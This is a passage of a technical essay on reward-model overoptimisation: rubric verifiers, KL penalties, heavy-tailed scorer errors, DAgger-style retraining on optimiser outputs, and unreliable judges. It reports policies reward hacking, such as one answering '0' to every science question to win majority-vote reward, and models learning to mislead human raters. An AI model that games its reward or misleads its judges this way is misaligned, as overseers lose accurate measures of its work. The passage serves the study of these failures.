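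An important limitation of the experiment is that the gold scorer is a learned model of the same family as the ones it graded. If they share a blind spot, outputs that exploit it will raise the measured gold score along with the small scorer's. The experiment also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people really want. True quality does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis of selection methods in which quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the errors.

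### The same pattern with rubrics

By 2026, many developers were replacing the single score with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model, called the verifier, checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They used three frontier models from different companies as the reference panel.

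Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the policy's newly earned credit was for criteria that all three panel members said it had not met. In the first worked example this share would stay constant, because half of each additional point is error however far the search goes. With the weak verifier it grew from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science ones. Each point gained later in training therefore reflected more error and less quality, as in the second example. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With the strong verifier, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score was still improving at the end of the run.

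A better verifier did not fix flaws in the rubrics. Panel members preferred the policy trained with the strong verifier to its starting model on 86% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78% when they judged overall quality without it. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little penalised errors or padding. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. In these cases the verifier applied the rubrics correctly, but the rubrics gave too little weight to these faults. Mahmoud and colleagues had the computing budget for only one training run per setting, so the exact figures could vary.

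*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divergence with a newer 8-billion-parameter policy. On medical questions, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell. If the stronger judge had only been stricter by a constant amount, its score would have kept rising with the training judge's. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak. Rewarding a random half of the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut always earned reward, reduced this fall to 16.4 points. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) also reports an eventual decline in clinical counselling and creative writing.

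### Stopping early and staying close

If true quality rises and then falls as $n$ grows, stopping at the peak avoids the decline but gives up the further gains that a perfect scorer would allow. In the second worked example, quality peaks at 2.2 at about $n = 100$, whereas selecting with a perfect scorer could reach 3.2 at $n = 1{,}000$.

Stopping early also requires knowing where the peak is, which can't be read from the training score. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, that score was highest at or near the last checkpoint, even where the panel's score had peaked much earlier. They found a substitute that doesn't require running the panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it, and in every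 run it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop, and GPT-4 judged the resulting policies better than those trained with a KL penalty.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked no better than early stopping, even though it lets the policy keep training within a limited distance of its starting point. For a given KL divergence, the penalty raised scores from the small scorer but not gold scores. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 and found similar reward hacking at all of them, as measured by the gold judge.

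The right penalty weight, $\beta$, is also hard to guess. The policy that maximises the penalised score is the one in the second worked example with $\lambda = 1/\beta$, so halving $\beta$ from 2 to 1 raises the blind spot's share of the output from 7% to 83%. But a penalty that is too strong can preserve the starting model's faults. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which ordinary training was already making reward hacking rarer. A strong penalty cancelled that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

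### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows mathematically that the KL penalty has a deeper problem, which depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and raising its mean by ten standard deviations requires at least 50 nats of KL divergence.

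By contrast, an error that exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ is heavy-tailed. The starting policy produces an error above 1,000 once in a million responses. A new policy that does so once in a hundred raises the average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of less than 0.1 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses also gains at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score however small the permitted KL divergence. Nearly all of that policy's responses are the same as before, so its average quality is practically unchanged as long as true quality is light-tailed.

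This is because the KL divergence averages over responses, so a large change in the probability of a very rare response adds little to it. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. The same problem arises without a KL penalty when responses are selected for scoring above a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the selected responses returns to that of the starting policy as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that score and quality can even become negatively correlated among the top scores.

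With light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, the result reverses, and weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues therefore tested two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. A direct search for high-scoring token sequences also found none whose gain in score would outweigh the penalty. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised a policy's average score by a few hundredths of a point, while moving it about 13 nats from the starting policy. The much stronger search by Zhang and colleagues has since found gibberish with enormous scores, but that alone doesn't make the tail heavy in the relevant sense, which depends on how probable such text is under the starting policy. For gibberish, that probability is minute.

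Kwa and colleagues suspect that Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall, even if errors were light-tailed, because the errors were not independent of quality. In their example, true quality has a standard normal distribution, and the scorer is exact except on responses with quality between −1 and 1, where its errors are normal with a variance of 4. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet very high scores come almost entirely from these middling responses with large positive errors, because true quality reaches such values far less often than the errors do. As the selection threshold rises, the average quality of the selected responses falls back towards zero.

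Capping the score rules out the extreme case but ignores real differences above the cap. Kwa and colleagues point out that this would be a serious mistake for a program that trades stocks, where a few huge gains and losses matter most. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) leaves the score unchanged and replaces the KL divergence in the penalty with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily. It proves that this prevents unlimited inflation of the score for a broad class of tails.

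### How far the data allow the optimiser to go

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the true qualities of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a policy with KL divergence $K$ whose designers have $M$ comparisons can improve average quality by at most

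$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term comes from a simple limit. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses, and in this model it provides no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than the best relevant response among those. The best of many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

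Once the KL divergence $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation, so the permitted divergence should grow only with that logarithm. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 would justify another 0.7 nats and raise the ceiling on improvement by less than 3%. Real scorers do generalise to responses that nobody has compared, but the square-root-of-logarithm form still fitted well when Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's design with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and up to 300,000 comparisons.

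The bound assumes that the pairs to compare are chosen without knowledge of which responses are good. Judging an optimiser's outputs breaks that assumption, because the search used earlier comparisons to select those outputs.

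## The argument for retraining on the optimiser's outputs

Comparisons collected before optimisation begins teach a scorer about ordinary inputs, few of which the optimiser will ever choose. Judging the optimiser's outputs puts each label on an input that the current scorer rates highly. The case for retraining on those labels has five premises:

1. The outputs lie where the scorer's errors now matter.
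2. A judge can label them correctly.
3. The scorer can fit the corrections without losing what it knew.
4. Each correction carries over to similar inputs.
5. The loop settles before the budget for judgements runs out.

### A worked example

Suppose that a design has one adjustable number $x$ between 0 and 5, and that its true quality is $U(x) = 4x - x^2$. The best design is at $x = 2$ and has a quality of 4. The designers don't know this formula. They have tested designs at $x = 0$, 0.5 and 1 and measured 0, 1.7 and 3.1, so the last two labels are off by −0.05 and +0.1. Their scorer is a quadratic, and only one quadratic passes through all three points:

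$$R(x) = 3.7x - 0.6x^2.$$

Between 0 and 1, this scorer is never wrong by more than 0.1. But it peaks at $x = 3.7/1.2 = 3.08$, where it predicts 5.70 and the true value is 2.83.

The designers now build that design, measure its quality exactly, and refit the quadratic to all four labels by least squares. The new scorer is roughly $-0.03 + 4.12x - 1.04x^2$. It peaks at $x = 1.99$, where the true quality rounds to 4.00. Another round moves the peak by only 0.003.

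An exact measurement at $x = 0.25$, in the middle of the familiar range, would have helped much less. It would have moved the peak to $x = 2.79$, where the true quality is 3.37. This is because the quadratic magnifies errors when it extrapolates. Its first prediction at 3.08 is a weighted sum of the three labels, with weights of 10.8, −25.7 and 15.9, so independent labelling errors typically grow about 32-fold. The designers would have to repeat each of the three original tests about a thousand times to determine the value at 3.08 as precisely as one equally noisy test there would.

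The quadratic meets all five premises, mainly because true quality is also quadratic. A straight line fails at least one of them. Fitted to the first three labels, it slopes upwards, so the optimiser picks $x = 5$, where the true quality is −5. Adding that label makes the line slope downwards, and the optimiser moves to $x = 0$. Further labels at 0 never reverse the slope, so the optimiser stays there.

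| Scorer and labels | Input with the highest score | Predicted quality | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, three original labels | 3.08 | 5.70 | 2.83 |
| Quadratic, with an exact label at 3.08 | 1.99 | 4.07 | 4.00 |
| Quadratic, with an exact label at 0.25 | 2.79 | 5.26 | 3.37 |
| Straight line, three original labels | 5 | 15.55 | −5 |
| Straight line, with an exact label at 5 | 0 | 2.10 | 0 |

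As labels at $x = 0$ accumulate, the line's prediction there approaches the correct value of 0. The loop therefore settles. The scorer is then accurate about the optimiser's output, but that output is 4 points worse than the best design.

### How a small average error becomes a large one

The first premise has a simple mathematical basis. Let $p$ be the training distribution, $q$ the distribution of the optimiser's outputs, and $e(x)$ the size of the scorer's error on input $x$. Then

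$$\mathbb{E}_q[e] = \sum_x \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,e(x) \;\le\; C\,\mathbb{E}_p[e], \qquad C = \max_x \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The average error on the optimiser's outputs is at most $C$ times the average error on familiar inputs. In the earlier example, the blind spot contained one response in 1,000, each overrated by 10 points, and reinforcement learning raised the blind spot's share of the output to 83%. The ratio $q/p$ inside the blind spot was then about 830, and the average error grew by the same factor, from 0.01 to 8.3. If the optimiser picks an input that the training distribution never produces, such as the design at 3.08, $C$ is infinite and accuracy on familiar inputs puts no limit on the error.

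A KL penalty makes $C$ finite. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that if all scores lie within a range of one point, the policy that maximises the penalised score changes the probability of any response by a factor of at most $\exp(1/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. A scoring function with an average error of 0.001 on familiar responses could then still have the largest possible error on every response the policy gives.

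Sampling the training data from $q$ removes the factor, because training then directly reduces the error on the optimiser's outputs. A half-and-half mixture of old and new data is nearly as good. Neither $p$ nor $q$ can exceed twice the mixture, so the average error on old inputs and the average error on new outputs are each at most twice the training error.

When the judge compares responses in pairs, the choice of pairs also matters. If both responses come from the blind spot, the comparison shows which of two overrated responses is better, but gives no direct evidence that ordinary responses are better than both. When 83% of outputs come from the blind spot, 28% of randomly drawn pairs contain one response from inside it and one from outside. When 99.9% of outputs come from it, only 0.2% of pairs do. Wu and colleagues' procedure avoids this problem by drawing one response from the current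 policy and the other from the starting model.

### DAgger and the moving target

The bound does not guarantee that a retrained scorer will be accurate on the outputs of the next search. Training on labelled samples from $q$ makes the scorer accurate on $q$, but the next search uses the retrained scorer, and the ratio between the new output distribution and $q$ may again be large.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addresses a problem of this kind in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. The usual method is to record what the expert does and train a policy to predict the expert's action in each situation. Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in situations the expert encounters. One mistake can lead to a situation the expert never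 encountered, where the policy may go wrong at every remaining step. Over $T$ steps, the expected extra cost can therefore grow as $T^2\varepsilon$. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, this bound is 1,000, which allows a mistake at every step.

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Run the policy, and have the expert supply the right action for every situation it reaches.
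3. Add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
4. Repeat the last two steps, then keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

The guarantee comes from the theory of online learning. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the average error of policy $\pi$ in the situations that the policy from round $i$ reaches. A learning method has no regret if, over many rounds, its average error approaches that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. Write $\varepsilon_N$ for that best policy's average error over $N$ rounds, and $\gamma_N$ for the remaining difference, which shrinks to zero. Then

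$$\min_i \ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N.$$

The first inequality holds because the best of several policies is at least as good as their average, and the second is the definition of no regret. Each $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ measures a policy in the situations it reaches itself, so the bound contains no ratio between distributions. If a single mistake adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the expected extra cost of the best policy is about $uT\varepsilon_N$. With $u = 5$ and the numbers above, this is 5 instead of 1,000.

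The proof requires an expert who can label any situation, a policy class containing at least one policy that does well on all the collected data, and a no-regret learner. Retraining on all past data is a no-regret method when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount. Neural networks generally don't have such losses. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to $T$. The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, or one picked from it at random, but not necessarily the last.

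In practice, the algorithm worked well with simple linear controllers. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart around a floating track in the racing game *Super Tux Kart*. A controller trained only on the person's laps kept falling off however many laps it learned from, because the laps were all similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. DAgger collected one lap per round, about 1,000 labelled images, and after 15 rounds the controller never fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so a controller trained only on the expert's play often got stuck up against one. The later rounds of DAgger supplied labels for those positions.

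### Refitting a model that a planner exploits

An imitator drifts into unfamiliar situations by accident, whereas an optimiser selects inputs because the scorer rates them highly. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Ross and Bagnell (2012), extends DAgger to a case with an optimiser. An engineer fits a model that predicts how a machine will respond to its controls, and a planner searches for the control policy with the lowest predicted cost. The model and a known cost function together serve as the scorer. Where data are scarce, the model may greatly underestimate the cost, and the planner is likely to choose a policy that takes the machine there.

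For a model fitted once to a fixed set of data, Ross and Bagnell prove that the planner's policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi') + \text{planning error} + \frac{c_{\hat\pi} + c_{\pi'}}{2}\,H\varepsilon.$$

Here $J$ is a policy's true cost, $\pi'$ is any comparison policy, $\varepsilon$ is the model's average error on its training distribution, and $H$ is a constant that depends on the range of costs and how far ahead they count. The factor $c_\pi$ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often policy $\pi$ produces the pair to how often the training distribution does. Nobody knows in advance which states and actions the planner's policy will produce, so $c_{\hat\pi}$ can be arbitrarily large. The bound holds with equality in some cases, so no proof can remove the factor in general.

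Their loop takes half of each round's data from running the latest policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's flights. It refits the model to everything collected so far and plans again. The best policy in the sequence then satisfies

$$J(\pi_{\text{best}}) \le J(\pi') + \text{planning error} + c_{\pi'}\,H\,(\varepsilon_{\text{class}} + \text{regret}),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the lowest average error that any model of the chosen type achieves on the collected data, and the regret shrinks to zero as the rounds continue. The factor $c_{\hat\pi}$ has disappeared.

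The factor $c_{\pi'}$ remains because the argument also needs a condition missing from the five premises, which is that data must already exist from the regions a good policy visits. The optimiser's outputs show where the scorer's ratings are too high, but an input that the scorer wrongly rates low never becomes an output, so nobody judges it. Retraining can therefore make the scorer accurate on everything the optimiser produces while the optimiser still misses something much better. The exploration data are meant to prevent this.

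Ross and Bagnell summarise the guarantee as saying that either the loop finds a good policy, or no model of the chosen type fits the collected data and the engineer needs a different type. The engineer can rely on this warning only if the two halves of the data stay in balance. In the straight-line example, labels at $x = 0$ eventually make up nearly the whole dataset, and the line fits those almost perfectly. Its average error therefore falls towards zero even though it still fits the tests at 0.5 and 1 badly. If half the weight stayed on the original three tests, the average error would still show the misfit.

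One test of the loop used a simulated helicopter, with four controls and a state described by 21 numbers, that had to hover in gusty conditions. The loop eventually performed well with all three sources of exploration data tested, while fitting the model once to the same amount of data worked with only one of them. A loop that used the expert's flights only in its first round improved for a while and then levelled off. The full loop eventually produced a controller that hovered better than the expert controller.

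### Whether anyone can judge the outputs

Running the optimiser shows where labels would be useful, but it is the labels that correct the scorer. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out, using information theory, that sampling from a policy creates no new information about what people prefer.

For the helicopter, the judge is the helicopter's actual response to its controls, which is right by definition. The designers in the worked example also had an exact measurement. With language models, the judge is usually a person or another model, and optimisation may produce responses that mislead it. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) assume an exact judge in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, and note that if the judge is inexact, the learned preferences will converge to the judge's own. More rounds then bring the scorer closer to the judge without making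 it a better measure of true quality.

Even an accurate judge's choices reveal little about the size of a large gap in quality between two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability $P$ that the judge picks the better response changes with the gap at a rate of $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when the responses are equally good and only 0.007 when they are five points apart. If a judge always prefers ordinary text to gibberish, those choices show that the gibberish is much worse, but not whether it is eight points worse or twenty. That may be enough for retraining, since the scorer only has to rank the gibberish low enough for the optimiser to avoid it.

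### Fitting the corrections without forgetting

The straight line at first predicts 3.15 at $x = 1$, close to the measured 3.1. After the correction at $x = 5$, it predicts 0.78 at $x = 1$, because a straight line cannot fit all the labels at once.

Most theoretical work on preference learning assumes realisability, which means that true quality is one of the functions the scorer can represent. Wu and colleagues make this assumption. Ross and Bagnell do not, so their bound includes an error term, $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$, that more data from the same distributions cannot remove.

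Keeping the old data helps a scorer stay accurate on earlier inputs. DAgger keeps all of it, but each round of the loop that Kim and colleagues analyse trains only on the newest batch. This is safe in their setting because the scorer can represent the true function exactly and the policy's outputs vary enough for each new batch to determine every coefficient. If the outputs became very similar, the newest batch would leave most coefficients undetermined, and a scorer trained on it could lose accuracy on other inputs.

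However, a simple scorer may be accurate enough if the optimiser stays in a small region. In one version of the helicopter test, the controls took effect after a delay that the linear model could not represent, but the loop still learned to hover well. Ross and Bagnell explain that noise and delay kept pushing the expert controller far from the hovering position, where the linear approximation behind it was less accurate. The loop instead fitted its linear model to the states that its own policy visited. The same scorer would probably fail if the optimiser moved between very different regions, as it did with the straight line.

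### How far one correction reaches

In the worked example, the label at 3.08 also corrected untested predictions. At $x = 5$, the quadratic's prediction went from 3.5 to −5.3, close to the true value of −5. One label could do this because a quadratic has only three coefficients. A scorer that stored a separate, unrelated score for each of 1,000 designs would have learned nothing from one label about the other 999.

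Theorists measure this difference with the eluder dimension, which *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) describes as controlling how long uncertainty can persist. A new input depends on the earlier ones, at a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, if any two functions the scorer can represent agree to within $\varepsilon$ on the new input whenever they nearly agree on the earlier ones. Two functions nearly agree if the square root of their summed squared differences on the earlier inputs is at most $\varepsilon$. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which none depends on those before it. It is therefore the largest number of inputs in a row on which a scorer can be wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ despite having fitted every earlier label.

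With exact labels, a quadratic can produce three surprises, and the table of 1,000 separate scores can produce 1,000. A scorer that adds up $d$ features with adjustable weights has dimension at most of order $d\ln(B/\varepsilon)$, where $B$ limits the size of the weights. *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022) uses this result. Increasing the precision tenfold adds only a fixed number of surprises per feature, so a few rounds of labels can correct such a scorer almost everywhere.

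Neural networks are very different. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that the eluder dimension is already exponential in the number of inputs for a single ReLU neuron, the standard building block of a neural network. The neuron outputs zero until a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and then its output rises. It can be active in only a small patch of the input space. The number of such patches that fit without overlapping grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so measuring zero in one patch doesn't rule out a high value in another.

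This is a worst case over every possible sequence of inputs. The textbook adds that a different algorithm can learn a single neuron far more efficiently, so a large eluder dimension does not prove that retraining must fail. But it does make these guarantees almost uninformative for scorers with billions of parameters, where only experiments can show how far a correction generalises. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found gives some reason for concern, because cutting it to less than half its length turned a very high score into a low one. Where scores change this sharply, a label that corrects one region may leave many neighbouring regions uncorrected.

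Retraining can also overcorrect. If the judged failures are mostly long responses, the retrained scorer may give all long responses lower scores, including good ones. The optimiser will then avoid those good responses, and the next round of outputs will contain few examples that could reveal the mistake.

### How many judgements the loop needs

Theorists usually answer this by bounding cumulative regret, the total over all rounds of how far each policy falls short of the best one. If the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average shortfall shrinks towards zero.

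Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, proves such a bound for preference learning from an evolving policy. Each round compares a response from the latest policy with one from a second policy, chosen to differ from it in ways that earlier comparisons leave uncertain. Jia's method then considers every reward model that fits the comparisons reasonably well and picks the policy with the largest improvement under the least favourable of them. After $K$ rounds, with one comparison in each, the cumulative regret is at most of order

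$$\kappa\,d\,\sqrt{K},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of features that the reward model uses, and $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/[P(1-P)]$, which is about 5 if no two responses differ by more than one point and about 150 if they can differ by five.

The average shortfall is therefore of order $\kappa d/\sqrt{K}$. Reducing it to $\varepsilon$ takes about $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many. With 100 features, $\kappa = 5$ and a target of 0.1 points, this is 25 million comparisons before constants and logarithms. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 for summarisation. A better algorithm could not improve the bound much in the worst case, because Jia also proves a lower bound of order $d\sqrt{K}$ on the total shortfall. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives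 the same square-root growth for a loop that refits the reward model to all the comparisons after each new one.

Jia's theorem assumes several of the premises: that the features are fixed, that true quality is a weighted sum of them, and that the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the true quality values. It then shows that the number of comparisons needed is finite and depends on the number of features rather than the number of possible responses. Real reward models learn their features during training, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them.

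A KL penalty can slow the growth of regret from a square root to a logarithm. Wu and colleagues prove this for a simple loop that trains the policy on the current best estimate of the scores. The loop needs no deliberate exploration because the penalised policy can still produce any response the starting model might give. But they measure regret against the best penalised policy, which may be much worse than the best policy overall, and the bound contains the factor $\exp(1/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that factor alone makes the bound uninformative for runs shorter than roughly 100,000 comparisons, and the bound is also multiplied by the eluder dimension.

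Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, goes further and considers only whether the highest-scoring response is really the best. Total regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the loop runs. This result assumes that every reward model under consideration scores one response above all others by at least some minimum margin, which excludes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It also does not show that the loop is necessary, because Kang proves that under the same assumptions, a fixed set of comparisons from the starting model identifies the best response, with an expected loss that falls exponentially as the set grows.

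Kim and colleagues compare the loop with labelling a fixed dataset of the starting model's responses. In their analysis, the number of comparisons needed depends on coverage, a number $C$ that is large when the starting model's responses rarely vary in the ways that matter for the target policy. The fixed dataset needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. The loop also needs a first batch of about $C$, since its first responses come from the same model. But once that batch has improved the policy, the next responses are more informative, and the total is about the larger of $C\ln(D/\varepsilon)$ and $D^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $D$ limits how far the target can be from the starting model. If $C = 10{,}000$, $D = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the fixed dataset needs about a million comparisons and the loop about 46,000, ignoring constants. With a first batch much smaller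 than $C$, the proof doesn't guarantee any improvement.

They also show that two rounds can be enough if half of each batch comes from a fixed set of responses chosen in advance to vary in every relevant direction. Like Ross and Bagnell's exploration data, this half covers inputs that the current policy would rarely produce.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a language model with nine billion parameters, updating both it and its reward model after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their best loop produced a policy that matched one trained on 200,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses. Retraining accounted for only part of the gain, because the loop also selected which responses to compare. For each prompt, it generated 16 responses and submitted the pair on which 100 versions of the reward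 model's final layers disagreed most. They extrapolate that a million comparisons collected this way would be as useful as a billion ordinary ones, but that is far beyond the range they tested.

Asghari and colleagues also found that earlier versions of the loop improved at first and then collapsed. Adding a small positive constant to every training signal for the policy prevented this, so the loop needed more than additional labels to stay stable. A much larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, acted as the judge, supplying all the labels and grading the final policies. Its labels were therefore correct by construction, and the saving applies to the number of labels needed when the judge cannot be fooled.

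## Who judges the optimiser's outputs, and what happens when the judge is misled

Most judges can be wrong, unlike the one in Asghari and colleagues' experiment. The optimiser's outputs can also be harder to judge than ordinary ones, because the optimiser selected them for scoring highly on a function trained to imitate the judge.

The Bradley–Terry loss shows what retraining does with a judge's mistakes. Suppose the scorer gives response $a$ a probability $P$ of beating response $b$, while the judge picks $a$ with probability $Q$. Each choice of $a$ pushes the gap between the two scores up with strength $1-P$, and each choice of $b$ pushes it down with strength $P$. The average push is

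$$Q(1-P) - (1-Q)P = Q - P.$$

The push disappears only when $P$ matches the rate at which the judge picks $a$, whether or not the judge is right. If $a$ is gibberish that scores five points above an ordinary answer, $P$ is 0.993, and a judge who always rejects the gibberish produces a push of −0.993, nearly the strongest possible. If $a$ is instead a persuasive wrong answer that scores the same as a correct one, and the judge picks it nine times in ten, the push is +0.4. Training on more of these labels will raise the wrong answer's lead to $\ln 9$, or 2.2 points.

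### From measurement to self-assessment

A judge is useful for retraining if it is right where the scorer is wrong. Physical measurement ranks first by that standard, because whether a molecule stops bacteria from growing doesn't depend on what the scorer predicted. The main risk is measuring the wrong thing. For example, a test of antibacterial activity doesn't show whether a compound is safe for patients.

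Experts with plenty of time are too slow and expensive to label much. Ordinary raters are cheaper, but they work under time limits and tend to make the same mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), ten engineering and computer science students judged programs, with ten minutes for each. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another, 0.59 with the results of the two simplest tests, and only 0.49 with the results of a full set of tests. The students often wrote a few simple tests, so they probably missed many of the same bugs, and collecting more of their votes would not have revealed those bugs.

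A stronger language model may be more careful than a hurried human rater, so which is the better judge depends on the task. But the model may have learned from much of the same text as the scorer and share some of its errors. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of where rewards come from, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) conclude that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence.

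The scorer itself is the worst choice of judge. Models that grade their own answers often appear to favour them, though *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes much of this to poor judgement on hard questions. Allowing for this reduced the apparent favouritism by 99% on a set of mathematics problems, but seven of eleven models still showed a significant preference for their own answers on a multiple-choice test. Both favouritism and poor judgement produce wrong labels.

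### Why a scorer cannot correct itself

If the scorer draws each label at random using its own probabilities, then $Q = P$ and the average push is zero. If it always labels the higher-scoring response the winner, then $Q = 1$, and the gibberish in the example gets a further push of 0.007 in its favour. The same objection applies to letting an old scorer choose the preferred answers for a new one. It does not apply to labels that developers assign by assumption, because those bring in outside knowledge.

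In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) consider a fixed automatic checker that accepts or rejects each response, and assume that it accepts every correct response and possibly some wrong ones. They prove that any alarm based on the training record would go off equally often whether or not some accepted responses are wrong. The record consists of the prompts, the responses, the checker's verdicts and anything computed from them. The checker gives the same verdicts in both cases, so training proceeds in the same way and produces the same distribution of records.

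Reducing the errors is just as hard. The record would be the same if the correct responses and the accepted errors were swapped, so no method that uses only the record can guarantee to make errors rarer without also making correct responses rarer. Adding a KL penalty doesn't avoid the problem, because it uses only the policy and the checker. Auditing particular accepted responses to establish whether they are correct does help, because it rules out some of these possibilities. Moya and colleagues derive a correction from such audits, and in their experiments it reduced accepted errors while increasing correct responses. The theorem assumes no prior knowledge of what a correct response looks like. People do have some, such as knowing that gibberish is wrong, but it comes from outside the checker.

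A model's own answers can supply a useful training signal for a while. In majority-vote training, a language model answers a question several times and the most common answer serves as the label. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, cites an experiment where only 37% of these labels were correct at the start of training but 92% of the rewards were. When the label was wrong, the model's wrong answers rarely matched it, so most of them correctly earned no reward. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies when such votes can replace verification, and notes that reinforcement learning may mostly sharpen what a model already does.

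Training also makes the majority answer more common when it is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how correct answers then earn nothing, while the wrong one gains votes with every update. In one run in *Checking the Checkers*, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a policy trained on science questions learned to answer "0" to every question. In one case, it calculated in its reasoning that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer and earned full reward because all its attempts agreed.

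Even a small amount of outside information can help. According to *Checking the Checkers*, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random. In another experiment, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a software tool approved were correct. Weighting votes by the tool's verdicts still beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding every answer it rejected did harm. An inaccurate judge can therefore help if its errors differ from the model's.

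### Raters misled by trained models

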